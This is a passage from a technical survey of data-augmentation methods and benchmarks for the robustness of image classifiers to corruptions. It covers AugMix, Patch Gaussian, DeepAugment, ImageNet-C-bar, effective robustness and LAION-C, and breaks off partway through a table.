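The two noise strengths differ because Kireev and colleagues tried five values for each version and kept the one that scored best. The 4.5-point difference between the versions therefore reflects both the clean images and the stronger noise. The clean images probably make the stronger noise usable, since a network that also trains on clean images loses less accuracy on them. Calibration error on corrupted images also fell, from 13.2% to 9.1%.

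The effect was more severe on ImageNet-100, a subset with a tenth of ImageNet's classes. When noise was added to every training image, the smallest of ten strengths worked best: σ = 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale. Even then, accuracy on corrupted images was slightly lower than with ordinary training, at 46.7% against 47.5%. Adding noise to half of each batch raised it to 55.2%, though accuracy on clean images fell from 86.6% to 83.8%.

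Adding noise to only half of each training batch does not fully solve the problem. On ImageNet-100, a network trained this way performed well on clean images and under heavy noise, but less well at noise levels in between. Its loss at σ = 0.2 was about 1.6 times its loss at σ = 0.45.

The natural way to cover the gap is to draw a different noise strength for each image, as Ford and colleagues did. Rusak and colleagues tried this with the five strengths in ImageNet-C. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rose to 67%, from 58% with a fixed σ of 0.5, but accuracy on non-noise corruptions fell from 47.1% to 45.2%. Varying the strength is therefore better for a developer who expects noise, while a single strong setting is better for one who wants noise training to help with blur and pixelation.

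### AugMix

In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) trained networks on many kinds of mild change instead of a single kind, such as noise, so that no one distortion came up often enough for the networks to memorize it. Their method uses simple operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for the combination of operations that gives the best accuracy. The operations include rotating the picture, sliding it sideways and posterizing it, which reduces the number of colour shades.

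For each training photograph, AugMix works as follows:

1. Pick one to three operations at random, each with a random strength, and apply them one after another. This is a chain.
2. Build two more chains from the same original photograph.
3. Draw three random weights that add up to 1, and average the three results with those weights.
4. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1, and mix the average with the original: m parts original to 1 − m parts average.
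5. Repeat all of this to make a second mixed picture.
6. Run the network on the original and both mixed pictures, and penalize it if the three predictions disagree.

Suppose one number in the image is originally 0.6. The first chain rotates the picture and leaves 0.2 at that position, the second shifts and posterizes it and leaves 0.5, and the third leaves 0.9. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.43. If m is 0.4, the mixed picture has 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.43, or about 0.50, at that position.

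Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a long chain of operations can quickly leave an image that no longer looks like a photograph. Averaging the images produced by several short chains, then blending the result with the original, combines many different changes while keeping the picture recognizable.

The training loss has two parts:

loss = L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀; p₁; p₂)

Here p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes for the original and the two mixed pictures. L is the ordinary classification loss, y is the correct label, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three predictions lie from their average M:

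M = (p₀ + p₁ + p₂) / 3

JS = ( KL[p₀‖M] + KL[p₁‖M] + KL[p₂‖M] ) / 3

KL[p‖M] is a standard measure of how much the probabilities p differ from the probabilities M. It is the sum of p · log(p/M) over all classes, and it is zero when p and M are identical.

Suppose the only classes are cat and dog, and the photograph shows a cat. The network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.8 on one mixed picture and 0.4 on the other. The average is 0.7, and JS is about 0.11 with natural logarithms. If the last prediction rises to 0.7, JS falls to about 0.02. Only the prediction for the original photograph is compared with the label, so the mixed pictures affect training only by pulling the three predictions together.

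Hendrycks and colleagues removed one component at a time to find out which ones matter, using a Wide ResNet and CIFAR-10-C:

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% |
| Random chains, no mixing | 17.0% |
| Random chains with the penalty | 14.7% |
| Mixed chains, no penalty | 13.1% |
| Full AugMix | 11.2% |

Variety alone provides most of the gain. The penalty seems to matter more on larger images. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, it raised AugMix's accuracy from 86.6% to 88.6% on CIFAR-10-C, and from 52.3% to 59.3% on the corrupted version of ImageNet-100.

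On ImageNet, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4. Error fell on all 15 corruption types, including the two that noise training tends to harm, and contrast improved the most. Clean error also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%. The AugMix network trained for 180 passes over the data, which may account for part of the improvement, but a network trained for equally long with AutoAugment reached only 72.7. Rusak and colleagues tested a released AugMix network and measured an mCE of 65, compared with 77 for an ordinary ResNet-50. Both numbers are lower than the AugMix developers' own, but the improvement is also about 12 points.

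Predictions also became steadier. On ImageNet-P, where photographs change slightly from frame to frame, AugMix lowered the mean flip rate from 57.2 to 37.4.

To keep the test fair, Hendrycks and colleagues left out every operation they thought overlapped with the benchmark. They dropped AutoAugment's changes of contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, and used no noise or blur. Rusak and colleagues doubt that training operations can be cleanly separated from the benchmark's corruptions, because posterized pictures look rather like heavily compressed JPEGs. The choice of operations also has to suit the labels. Swapping a bird's colours can make it look like another species, and training then teaches the network to ignore the colours that distinguish the two.

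### Noise in patches

In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) designed Patch Gaussian to make networks more robust without reducing their accuracy on clean images. Gaussian augmentation made networks more robust to noise but less accurate on clean images. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image, improved clean accuracy but not robustness. Patch Gaussian adds noise only inside a random square. As the square grows, the method becomes ordinary Gaussian augmentation. As the noise grows, it approaches Cutout, because very strong noise destroys everything in the square.

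On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square patch of each image, raised a Wide ResNet's clean accuracy from 96.2% to 96.6%. Ordinary Gaussian augmentation, which adds noise to the whole image, lowered it to 94.1%. Patch Gaussian also cut errors on corrupted images by about a fifth, compared with a ninth for ordinary augmentation. On corruptions other than noise, Patch Gaussian cut errors by 14%, while ordinary augmentation brought almost no improvement. The clean area around the patch probably lets the network keep using fine detail where it is reliable.

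The result on ImageNet was weaker. Patch Gaussian lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 75.3 to 71.4, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 76.4% to 76.0%. Lopes and colleagues chose the patch size and noise strength by accuracy on Gaussian noise, without looking at ImageNet-C, which makes their scores more trustworthy than those of methods tuned on it.

### Learned noise

Training on other noise distributions may work better than training on Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues trained a small second network, a generator, to produce the noise that harms the classifier most. The generator treats each pixel separately, so it cannot produce spatial patterns, and the overall size of its noise is fixed. It can only change how often small, large, positive and negative values occur.

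The classifier and the generator then train alternately. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from earlier versions, to keep the classifier robust to the earlier noise. At regular intervals, a new generator starts from scratch, in case the old one is stuck producing noise that the classifier already handles.

An ordinary ResNet-50 was far more vulnerable to the learned noise than to Gaussian noise. The median l2 size needed to cause an error was 16.2 for learned noise and 39.0 for Gaussian noise. After training, the classifier tolerated much larger noise of both kinds. Its median for Gaussian noise rose to 136.7, nearly twice the 74.8 reached with tuned Gaussian augmentation.

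That large improvement hardly carried over to other corruptions. Accuracy on ImageNet-C without the noise types was 47.7%, compared with 47.1% after training with tuned Gaussian noise. A network can apparently keep improving on noise long after this stops helping with other corruptions. In a second version, the generator could form patterns up to three pixels wide, which look a little like snowflakes. Accuracy on snow rose from 36% to 39%, but the average without the noise types was 47.0%, no better than before.

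### Stylized images and DeepAugment

Training on a mix of ordinary images and Geirhos and colleagues' stylized photographs, which are repainted with unrelated textures, also improves robustness. Rusak and colleagues measured an mCE of 69 for a ResNet-50 trained this way, compared with 77 for ordinary training. Performance improved on noise, snow and pixelation, but not on zoom blur. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to 74.6%.

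Stylized images also help with corruptions that noise training handles poorly. When Rusak and colleagues combined them with Gaussian noise, accuracy rose from 44% to 57% on fog and from 39% to 53% on contrast, higher than either method reached alone. The two may work well together because stylizing an image changes the colours and brightness of whole regions, which adding noise does not. The combination lowered accuracy on defocus blur and zoom blur by about six points.

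DeepAugment also distorts whole pictures, but it uses neural networks. It feeds each photograph through a network designed to reproduce images and randomly alters the network's internal calculations, so the picture comes out warped, smeared or discoloured. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes the results as radically different from the usual geometric and camera-based changes. Developers can generate the distorted pictures once, before training starts, and store them.

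According to *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), DeepAugment lowers a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 60.4, with a clean error of 23.3%. Adding AugMix lowers the mCE to 53.6, the best score on Hendrycks and Dietterich's restricted leaderboard, with a clean error of 24.2%. The network trained with both has lower error than an ordinary ResNet-50 on every corruption type, including fog and contrast.

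### The methods side by side

Developers use different baselines and training schedules, so the scores they report are hard to compare. Rusak and colleagues collected ResNet-50 results for most of these methods on the released ImageNet-C files, taking the Patch Gaussian scores from Lopes and colleagues. All figures are accuracies.

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | Without noise types | Fog | Contrast |
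|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% | 46% | 39% |
| Patch Gaussian | 76.0% | 43.6% | 43.7% | 54% | 39% |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% | 47% | 43% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 47% | 51% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% | 44% | 39% |
| Learned noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% | 44% | 43% |
| Learned noise with patterns, plus stylized images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% | 55% | 49% |

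Training on Gaussian noise beats AugMix on the full benchmark, but only because three of the 15 corruption types are noise. On the other 12, AugMix leads by more than three points, and it is the only method in the table that improves clean accuracy. The combination in the last row barely exceeds AugMix on those 12 types and loses more than three points on clean images, so AugMix is the better choice for most purposes.

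### Augmentation and larger training sets

These results come from methods developed from 2018 to 2020 and networks trained only on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They do not show whether augmentation still helps a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images. Those images already include many blurred, dark and badly compressed pictures, so artificial ones may add little. Similarly, recomputing batch normalization statistics brought almost no benefit after training on Instagram images.

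Augmentation and extra training data seem to help with different kinds of images. *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports that on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an error of 53.2%, compared with 62.8% for one pretrained on ten times as much data. On ImageNet-A, which contains uncorrupted but difficult photographs, the network pretrained on more data did better, with an accuracy of 11.4% compared with 3.9%.

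*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that some models trained on far more data, such as the Instagram images, outperform DeepAugment on ImageNet-R. That data may include many paintings and drawings, in which case ImageNet-R was more similar to these models' training data than to that of the other models.

*ImageNet-D* (2024), a more recent test with computer-generated pictures of objects, also found more benefit from data than from augmentation. Prior training on a large dataset improved accuracy on these pictures, while DeepAugment slightly reduced it, from 10.2% to 9.4%, even though it lowered mCE by 11.4 points.

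## Whether gains carry over to new corruptions and real photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage researchers from training networks on the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and ask anyone who does to say so clearly. They want the benchmark to measure how well a network handles corruptions it was not trained on, the way people easily handle a new Instagram filter. Researchers may still train on any other images and distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich give uniform noise as an example of a permitted distortion, although it looks much like the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C.

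Benchmark scores would mean little if networks could train on the test corruptions. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on four of them: Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression. Its average accuracy over 38 sets of corrupted images was 51.8%, compared with 42.1% for ordinary training and 50.8% for AugMix. That average is higher than AugMix's, but it leaves out a drop in clean accuracy from 76.1% to 72.7%. Another network, trained on fog alone, averaged only 37.9%, even though the average includes fog. With some exceptions, these networks were robust only to the corruptions they had trained on.

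### What counts as unseen

A developer can obey the rule and still train on images that look like the test images. For example, a row of five pixels with one bright dot might have the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Averaging this row with copies shifted right by one and two places gives 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓. This turns the dot into a streak, as a simple horizontal motion blur would, although the developer used no blur program.

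Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested whether such overlaps matter. They trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each with a single basic operation, such as shifting the image sideways, and overlaid several random versions of that operation on each training image. None of the networks trained on motion blur, but those trained with geometric operations did much better on it than an ordinary network, while those trained with colour operations did no better.

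AugMix also averages shifted and rotated copies of an image. According to *The Many Faces of Robustness*, AugMix lowers a ResNet-50's corruption error on motion blur from 78 to 59, the largest drop among the 15 corruption types. AugMix includes no blur operation, but training on superimposed shifted copies gives a network some preparation for motion blur.

### Minimal sample distance

To measure how similar an augmentation is to a corruption, Mintun and colleagues first turn every image transform into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. They use a network trained on clean images with only the usual crops and flips, and take the values in its last hidden layer, from which it computes its answer. If g(x) stands for those values when the input is image x, the feature vector of a transform t is

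f(t) = average over images x of [ g(t(x)) − g(x) ]

Subtracting g(x) removes most of what the photograph contributes and leaves the effect of the transform. Two transforms get similar vectors when they change the network's internal values in similar ways, even if their programs have nothing in common. For CIFAR-10, Mintun and colleagues average over the same 100 images each time.

An augmentation produces many different transforms, because it draws its operations and strengths at random. The minimal sample distance (MSD) is the distance from a corruption to the nearest of them:

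MSD = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − F ‖

Here A is a sample of 100,000 transforms from the augmentation, F is the corruption's feature vector averaged over 100 random instances, and ‖ ‖ is straight-line distance. A small value means the augmentation at least occasionally produces something like the corruption.

The distance between the average augmentation and the average corruption, the more obvious measure, penalizes augmentations for being varied. Suppose feature vectors had only two numbers, with motion blur at (4, 0) and impulse noise at (0, 4). An augmentation that produces each of them half the time has its average at (2, 2), about 2.8 away from both. It still prepares a network for both corruptions, and its minimal sample distance to each is zero.

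Mintun and colleagues checked this reasoning by training networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise and testing them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in training, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but test error and the minimal sample distance both stayed low until the share was almost zero. They suggest that networks are good at memorizing rare training examples, so a few similar images are enough to keep error low.

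In a further experiment, Mintun and colleagues used AugMix without its penalty for inconsistent predictions. They drew 100,000 AugMix transforms and ranked them by distance from the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. A network trained on only about 100 of the nearest transforms slightly outperformed one trained on AugMix's usual unlimited supply. Training on only the most similar transforms improved performance by about one percentage point, while training on the least similar ones reduced it by about five. Developers can therefore add unrelated operations to an augmentation with little loss in performance, as long as some operations similar to the corruptions remain.

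### How well distance predicts error

For a broader test, Mintun and colleagues took nine simple operations, five geometric and four affecting colour, and built an augmentation from each of the 512 possible subsets. They trained a network with each augmentation and compared the network's error on each CIFAR-10-C corruption with the augmentation's distance from that corruption.

They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the networks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types, reaching 0.86 for motion blur and 0.90 for impulse noise. The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Using a different network to compute the feature vectors gave similar results, except that the correlation for brightness fell to 0.08.

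Mintun and colleagues suspect that their features represent brightness poorly because it is a single property that already varies greatly between photographs. Another possible reason is that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks make few errors on brightened images, so there is little difference in error for any measure to predict. Neither explanation clearly applies to JPEG compression, on which ordinary networks make far more errors.

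Some augmentations are also close, by this distance, to corruptions with different names. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square of the image, is close to both glass blur and the noise types, probably because the glass-blur program shuffles neighbouring pixels. Solarizing, which inverts the bright parts of an image, is close to impulse noise. A developer who removed only augmentations with the same names as the test corruptions would keep both.

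Correlation alone does not prove that similarity lowers the error, since a subset with more operations might help for other reasons. The experiments with mixtures and with ranked AugMix transforms are stronger evidence, because Mintun and colleagues deliberately varied the similarity, and the error changed with it.

### ImageNet-C-bar

If augmentations work by resembling the test corruptions, they should help less on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, keeping them weak enough that people could still recognize the pictures. They sampled 100,000 candidate benchmarks, each with ten of the new corruptions at strengths that kept an ordinary network's average error within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C.

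Mintun and colleagues computed the distance from each corruption in a candidate to the closest corruption in ImageNet-C, this time using average feature vectors for both. The ten types that contributed the most distance across all the candidates became the new benchmark. These include a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, concentric waves, sparkles and a distortion like light passing through water. They settled the selection procedure before looking at results for any augmentation, so they did not choose corruptions to make a particular method fail.

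The table gives ResNet-50 errors with both sets of corruptions applied in memory. The last two columns give the reduction from the ordinary network's error.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
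| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Learned noise with patterns | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method gains less on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C, so an ImageNet-C score overstates how well these networks would handle other kinds of damage. But every method still beats ordinary training, and DeepAugment with AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage. The share kept depends heavily on the method. Patch Gaussian and AugMix score almost the same on ImageNet-C, but AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian about an eighth. Methods that produce a wider variety of images generally keep more of their gains, presumably because some of those images are more likely to resemble a new corruption.

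To check whether the new corruptions were harder for every robust network, Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that owe their robustness mainly to other things, such as architecture or extra training data. Three did two to three points better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the other two did at most 1.1 points worse. This makes it more likely that the augmented networks did worse on ImageNet-C-bar because their training images no longer resembled the test images.

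Similarity to the corruptions in ImageNet-C may not explain every loss. Stylized photographs look unlike any of those corruptions, but training on stylized photographs still lost two thirds of its benefit on ImageNet-C-bar. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this training helps mainly with corruptions that affect fine detail, which are less common in ImageNet-C-bar.

Some of the remaining gains may also come from corruptions that are less new than intended. All the methods lower the error on one called blue noise sample, and DeepAugment with AugMix lowers it from 68.6% to 34.9%. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that this corruption is conceptually close to ImageNet-C's impulse noise, and that their measure may not have captured the similarity. On the eight types that remain without it and the checkerboard, Patch Gaussian's average error is 57.2% and AutoAugment's is 57.3%, almost the same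 as the ordinary network's 57.4%. AugMix lowers the average to 54.3%, and DeepAugment with AugMix to 49.8%. On inverse sparkles, even DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error only from 76.7% to 74.3%.

The CIFAR-10 version of the new benchmark includes a more familiar defect, transverse chromatic aberration, in which a lens produces coloured fringes along edges. AugMix lowered a network's error on it from 42.9% to 19.2%. Patch Gaussian raised it to 59.5%, even though it lowered average error on CIFAR-10-C from 27.0% to 17.0%. A developer who chose Patch Gaussian for its CIFAR-10-C average would have made the network considerably less accurate on images from a cheap lens with this defect.

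Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to a training set and corruptions to a test set, and point out that both sets are tiny. ImageNet-C, for example, has only 15 types of corruption. Mintun and colleagues recommend that developers tune their methods on one group of corruptions and test on a dissimilar group. The four extra types supplied with ImageNet-C don't suit this purpose well because they closely resemble the other 15.

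### Accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts

ImageNet-C-bar's corruptions are still synthetic. To find out whether robustness to synthetic corruptions helps with real photographs, researchers need test sets of unmodified pictures that differ from ImageNet's in some way. They also need to account for differences in clean accuracy, as relative mCE does.

Ranking networks by their accuracy on new photographs can hide how much accuracy each one loses relative to the standard test. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical networks. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on new photographs, while the other scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the new photographs, but it loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

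Their solution, effective robustness, compares a network with others of the same clean accuracy:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the network's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the new photographs. The function β gives the accuracy on the new photographs expected of an ordinary network with that standard accuracy. Suppose ordinary networks that score 76% on the standard test typically score 64% on the new photographs. A network that scores 76% on the standard test but 67% on the new photographs then has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

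To obtain β, Taori and colleagues plotted the two accuracies of 78 ordinary ImageNet networks and fitted a straight line. They first converted each accuracy a to ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a step from 98% to 99% is larger than one from 50% to 51%. The line fits very well on most of their test sets.

A training method can lower both accuracies and still raise effective robustness, ρ, if acc₂ falls by less than the line predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in acc₂ that a method produces. For example, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos, where a network had to label a frame and all its close neighbours correctly. Among ResNet-50 networks, their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, so ordinary training would have given higher accuracy on these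 videos.

### New photographs and video frames

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet networks, 86 of which were designed or trained to be robust. One of the test sets, ImageNetV2, contains new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. People are about equally accurate on both sets, but networks lose accuracy on the new photographs, and their accuracy on ImageNet predicts the loss almost perfectly.

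Robustness to corruptions was a poor guide to which networks would do better than predicted. Its correlation with effective robustness was only 0.24 on ImageNetV2 and close to zero on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual poses and places. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix averaged 58.3% accuracy on corrupted images, nearly 17 points above an ordinary ResNet-50, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was less than one point higher (−0.08 points, compared with −0.77).

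The main exceptions were networks trained on much more data, and even their gains were small and inconsistent. The best of them reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Taori and colleagues concluded that the robustness methods of the time offered "little to no improvement" on the natural shifts they tested.

Their evidence is strong for ImageNetV2 but has less bearing on fog or blur. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs, so there is little reason to expect training on distorted images to help with it. It is also unclear how much of the accuracy drop is due to a weakness of the networks. *The Many Faces of Robustness* cites an estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that correcting for statistical biases in how ImageNetV2 was assembled shrinks the drop from 11–14 points to 3.6.

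The result was different for single frames from videos, where the correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness was 0.61 on one set and 0.52 on another. Taori and colleagues mention this as a subject for later work, but it is directly relevant to the dispute because video frames often have the kinds of damage that ImageNet-C imitates.

### Naturally blurred photographs

*The Many Faces of Robustness* tests networks on blur that occurs in real photographs. It uses 1,000 pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, found by searching Flickr for the class names together with the word "blurry". It compares networks' errors on these pictures with their errors on ImageNet-C's four blur types. The table gives results for ResNet-50 networks.

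| Training | Error on synthetic blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 61% | 56.7% |
| Prior training on ten times as much data | 59% | 54.8% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |

The networks rank in nearly the same order on both kinds of blur. The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix does best on real blur, but it makes slightly more errors on clean ImageNet photographs than the ordinary network, so better general accuracy cannot explain its advantage. That advantage is robustness in Taori and colleagues' sense, although nobody computed ρ for these pictures.

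The benefit is much smaller on real blur, however. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers error by 20 points on synthetic blur and 7 on real blur. AugMix alone lowers it by 11 points on synthetic blur and about 4 on real blur. Prior training on more data lowers it by 6 and about 4, so a larger share of its benefit carries over. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that robustness from sources other than augmentation carried over better. With only 1,000 photographs, differences of a point or two could be due to chance, but a difference of 7 points probably is not.

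Flickr users also choose which pictures to upload and which to call blurry. Some of the blur may be deliberate, and very bad photographs are probably missing. The pictures have no sharp versions to compare against, so it is impossible to tell how many errors come from blur and how many from awkward poses or cluttered backgrounds.

The same researchers used photographs of shopfronts from Google StreetView to test the effects of changes in camera, date and country. They trained networks to recognize 20 kinds of business from pictures that a new camera system had taken in North America in 2019. An ordinary network had an error of 27.2% on similar pictures and 28.6% on pictures from an older camera system, an increase too small for any method to reduce by much. Pictures from France raised its error to 56.7%. AugMix lowered that only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%.

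The result was similar for clothing photographs with unusual zoom, unusual viewpoints or partly hidden garments. AugMix raised the average score on these photographs from 55.1 to 57.3, but it raised the score on ordinary clothing photographs slightly more, from 77.6 to 80.4.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* presents its results on blur and on artistic renditions as a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. The claim is reasonable for blur, but the researchers did not test photographs taken in real fog, snow or darkness, so they had no direct evidence that ImageNet-C's other corruptions predict performance on their natural counterparts.

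### Does similarity explain the conflict?

Mintun and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they used different photographs. If so, robustness to a synthetic corruption should carry over to real pictures that look similar, but not to those that don't. They did not test this, but Taori and colleagues published some figures that allow a partial test. The table shows how closely robustness to individual corruptions, applied in memory, correlates with effective robustness on four sets of unmodified pictures.

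| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet video frames | YouTube frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 0.27 | −0.07 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Defocus blur | 0.27 | −0.04 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Pixelation | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| JPEG compression | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Contrast | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Fog | 0.14 | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.07 |

The pattern is roughly what Mintun and colleagues would expect. Video frames are often blurred or short of detail and seldom foggy, and robustness to blur and pixelation predicts performance on them far better than robustness to fog does. ObjectNet is difficult because of its objects' poses and settings, and robustness to any of the corruptions in the table doesn't help predict performance on it.

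Correlations like these may not be causal. When Taori and colleagues used the released ImageNet-C files, robustness to brightness changes had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But a network trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNetV2, close to the −0.36 points of an ordinary network otherwise trained the same way. Networks that withstand brightness changes may do well on ImageNetV2 for another reason, such as more varied training data.

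Training experiments are better evidence, and on the YouTube frames they support the idea that gains carry over to images resembling the training corruption. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG compression raised its accuracy on these frames by 6.3 points, more than any other single corruption that Taori and colleagues list. Online videos are compressed, so similarity is a natural explanation. The same network had an effective robustness of −0.21 points on ImageNetV2. However, the YouTube set is small, and its categories match ImageNet's poorly. Training on greyscale photographs also raised accuracy on the YouTube frames, by 1.8 points, for no obvious visual reason.

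Visual similarity explains the results on artistic renditions less well. On ImageNet-R, the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has an effective robustness of 10.2 points, the clearest case in which training on synthetically altered images helped with unmodified ones. Paintings and toys do not look much like the output of AugMix, which mostly slides, rotates and recolours photographs. If visual similarity were decisive, training on stylized images, which have the textures of paintings, should help much more than AugMix. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, stylized images lower the error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 58.5%, and AugMix lowers it to 58.9%. Both may work by making networks less dependent on texture rather than by showing them images that resemble the test.

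Similarity therefore explains much of the disagreement about blur, video frames and ordinary photographs, but not every case where gains carry over. A direct test would measure the distance between augmentations and real damage. This is difficult because calculating a feature vector requires the same image with and without the damage, and a photograph taken in fog has no clear version to subtract. Photographs of the same street, taken by a fixed camera in clear and foggy weather, would come close to such a pair if the rest of the scene stayed the same.

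## Corruption tests for models trained on web-scale data

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C for networks trained only on ImageNet, which would not have seen heavy blur or noise before the test. Many newer models learn from web-scale collections, which hold hundreds of millions or billions of images gathered from the internet with little filtering. LAION-400M and LAION-2B are two public examples. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that ImageNet-C no longer tests generalization in models trained on such collections, and introduces a benchmark with distortions that hardly ever occur online.

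### Why web data undermines ImageNet-C

If web-scale training sets contain blurred, noisy and compressed images, and a test of generalization needs inputs unlike those in the training set, then ImageNet-C may not test generalization in web-trained models. A model that does well on it may simply have seen plenty of blur and noise before. CLIP, for example, is much more accurate than ImageNet-trained networks on the older benchmarks, but Li and colleagues think this may only reflect a smaller gap between its training images and the test images.

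A corruption benchmark tests generalization to unseen corruptions only if the model has not trained on them, so Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Training on web images unintentionally breaks that rule if those images contain similar corruptions. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and for related concepts, and easily found similar-looking pictures of all four kinds: noise, blur, weather and digital damage.

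A search like this shows that such pictures exist, but not how common they are. Even if they are rare, they may help prepare a model for corruptions, since Mintun and colleagues found that about 100 well-chosen transforms were enough to prepare a CIFAR-10 network. However, their network was trained on the same few transforms repeatedly, while a model trained on billions of images may encounter each one only a few times.

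For numerical evidence, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the averages and the spread of two image collections' features, in this case features from a version of CLIP. For a single feature with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it is

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

The full version also takes account of correlations between features. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

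The gap supports the claim that LAION-C is less familiar, but neither FID measures how familiar blur or noise is. Both test sets consist of altered ImageNet photographs, and even unaltered ones would lie some distance from LAION's mixture of web pictures. The FID also compares whole collections, so a test set of only blurred photographs would lie far from LAION even if LAION contained millions of them, because most LAION pictures are sharp. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the distance to the nearest training example instead of the average one.

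Li and colleagues also infer from difficulty that LAION-C is less familiar to their models than ImageNet-C. The models' scores level off on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes but vary widely on LAION-C. However, a distortion can also be difficult because it hides the subject, as some of LAION-C's do. A more direct test would train two models on the same web collection, with the blurred and noisy pictures removed for one of them, and compare their ImageNet-C scores.

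Even if both premises hold, accuracy on familiar corruptions still matters in practice. A company choosing a model for a delivery robot needs to know how often the model fails on blurred images, whether or not it saw such images in training. ImageNet-C can still be used to measure this. For a web-trained model, though, a high score is weak evidence of robustness to untested corruptions.

### Six artificial distortions

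LAION-C starts with 4,368 ImageNet photographs, 273 for each of 16 classes such as dog, boat, chair and bottle. Li and colleagues excluded pictures that showed objects from two classes. They produced 131,040 images by applying six distortions at five levels of severity, over which accuracy falls from nearly perfect to chance.

| Distortion | Method | Level 1 → level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small photograph of similar colour | Tiles 4 → 28 pixels wide |
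| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and separates the colours | 4 → 20 regions |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short coloured line segments | 224 → 60 columns |
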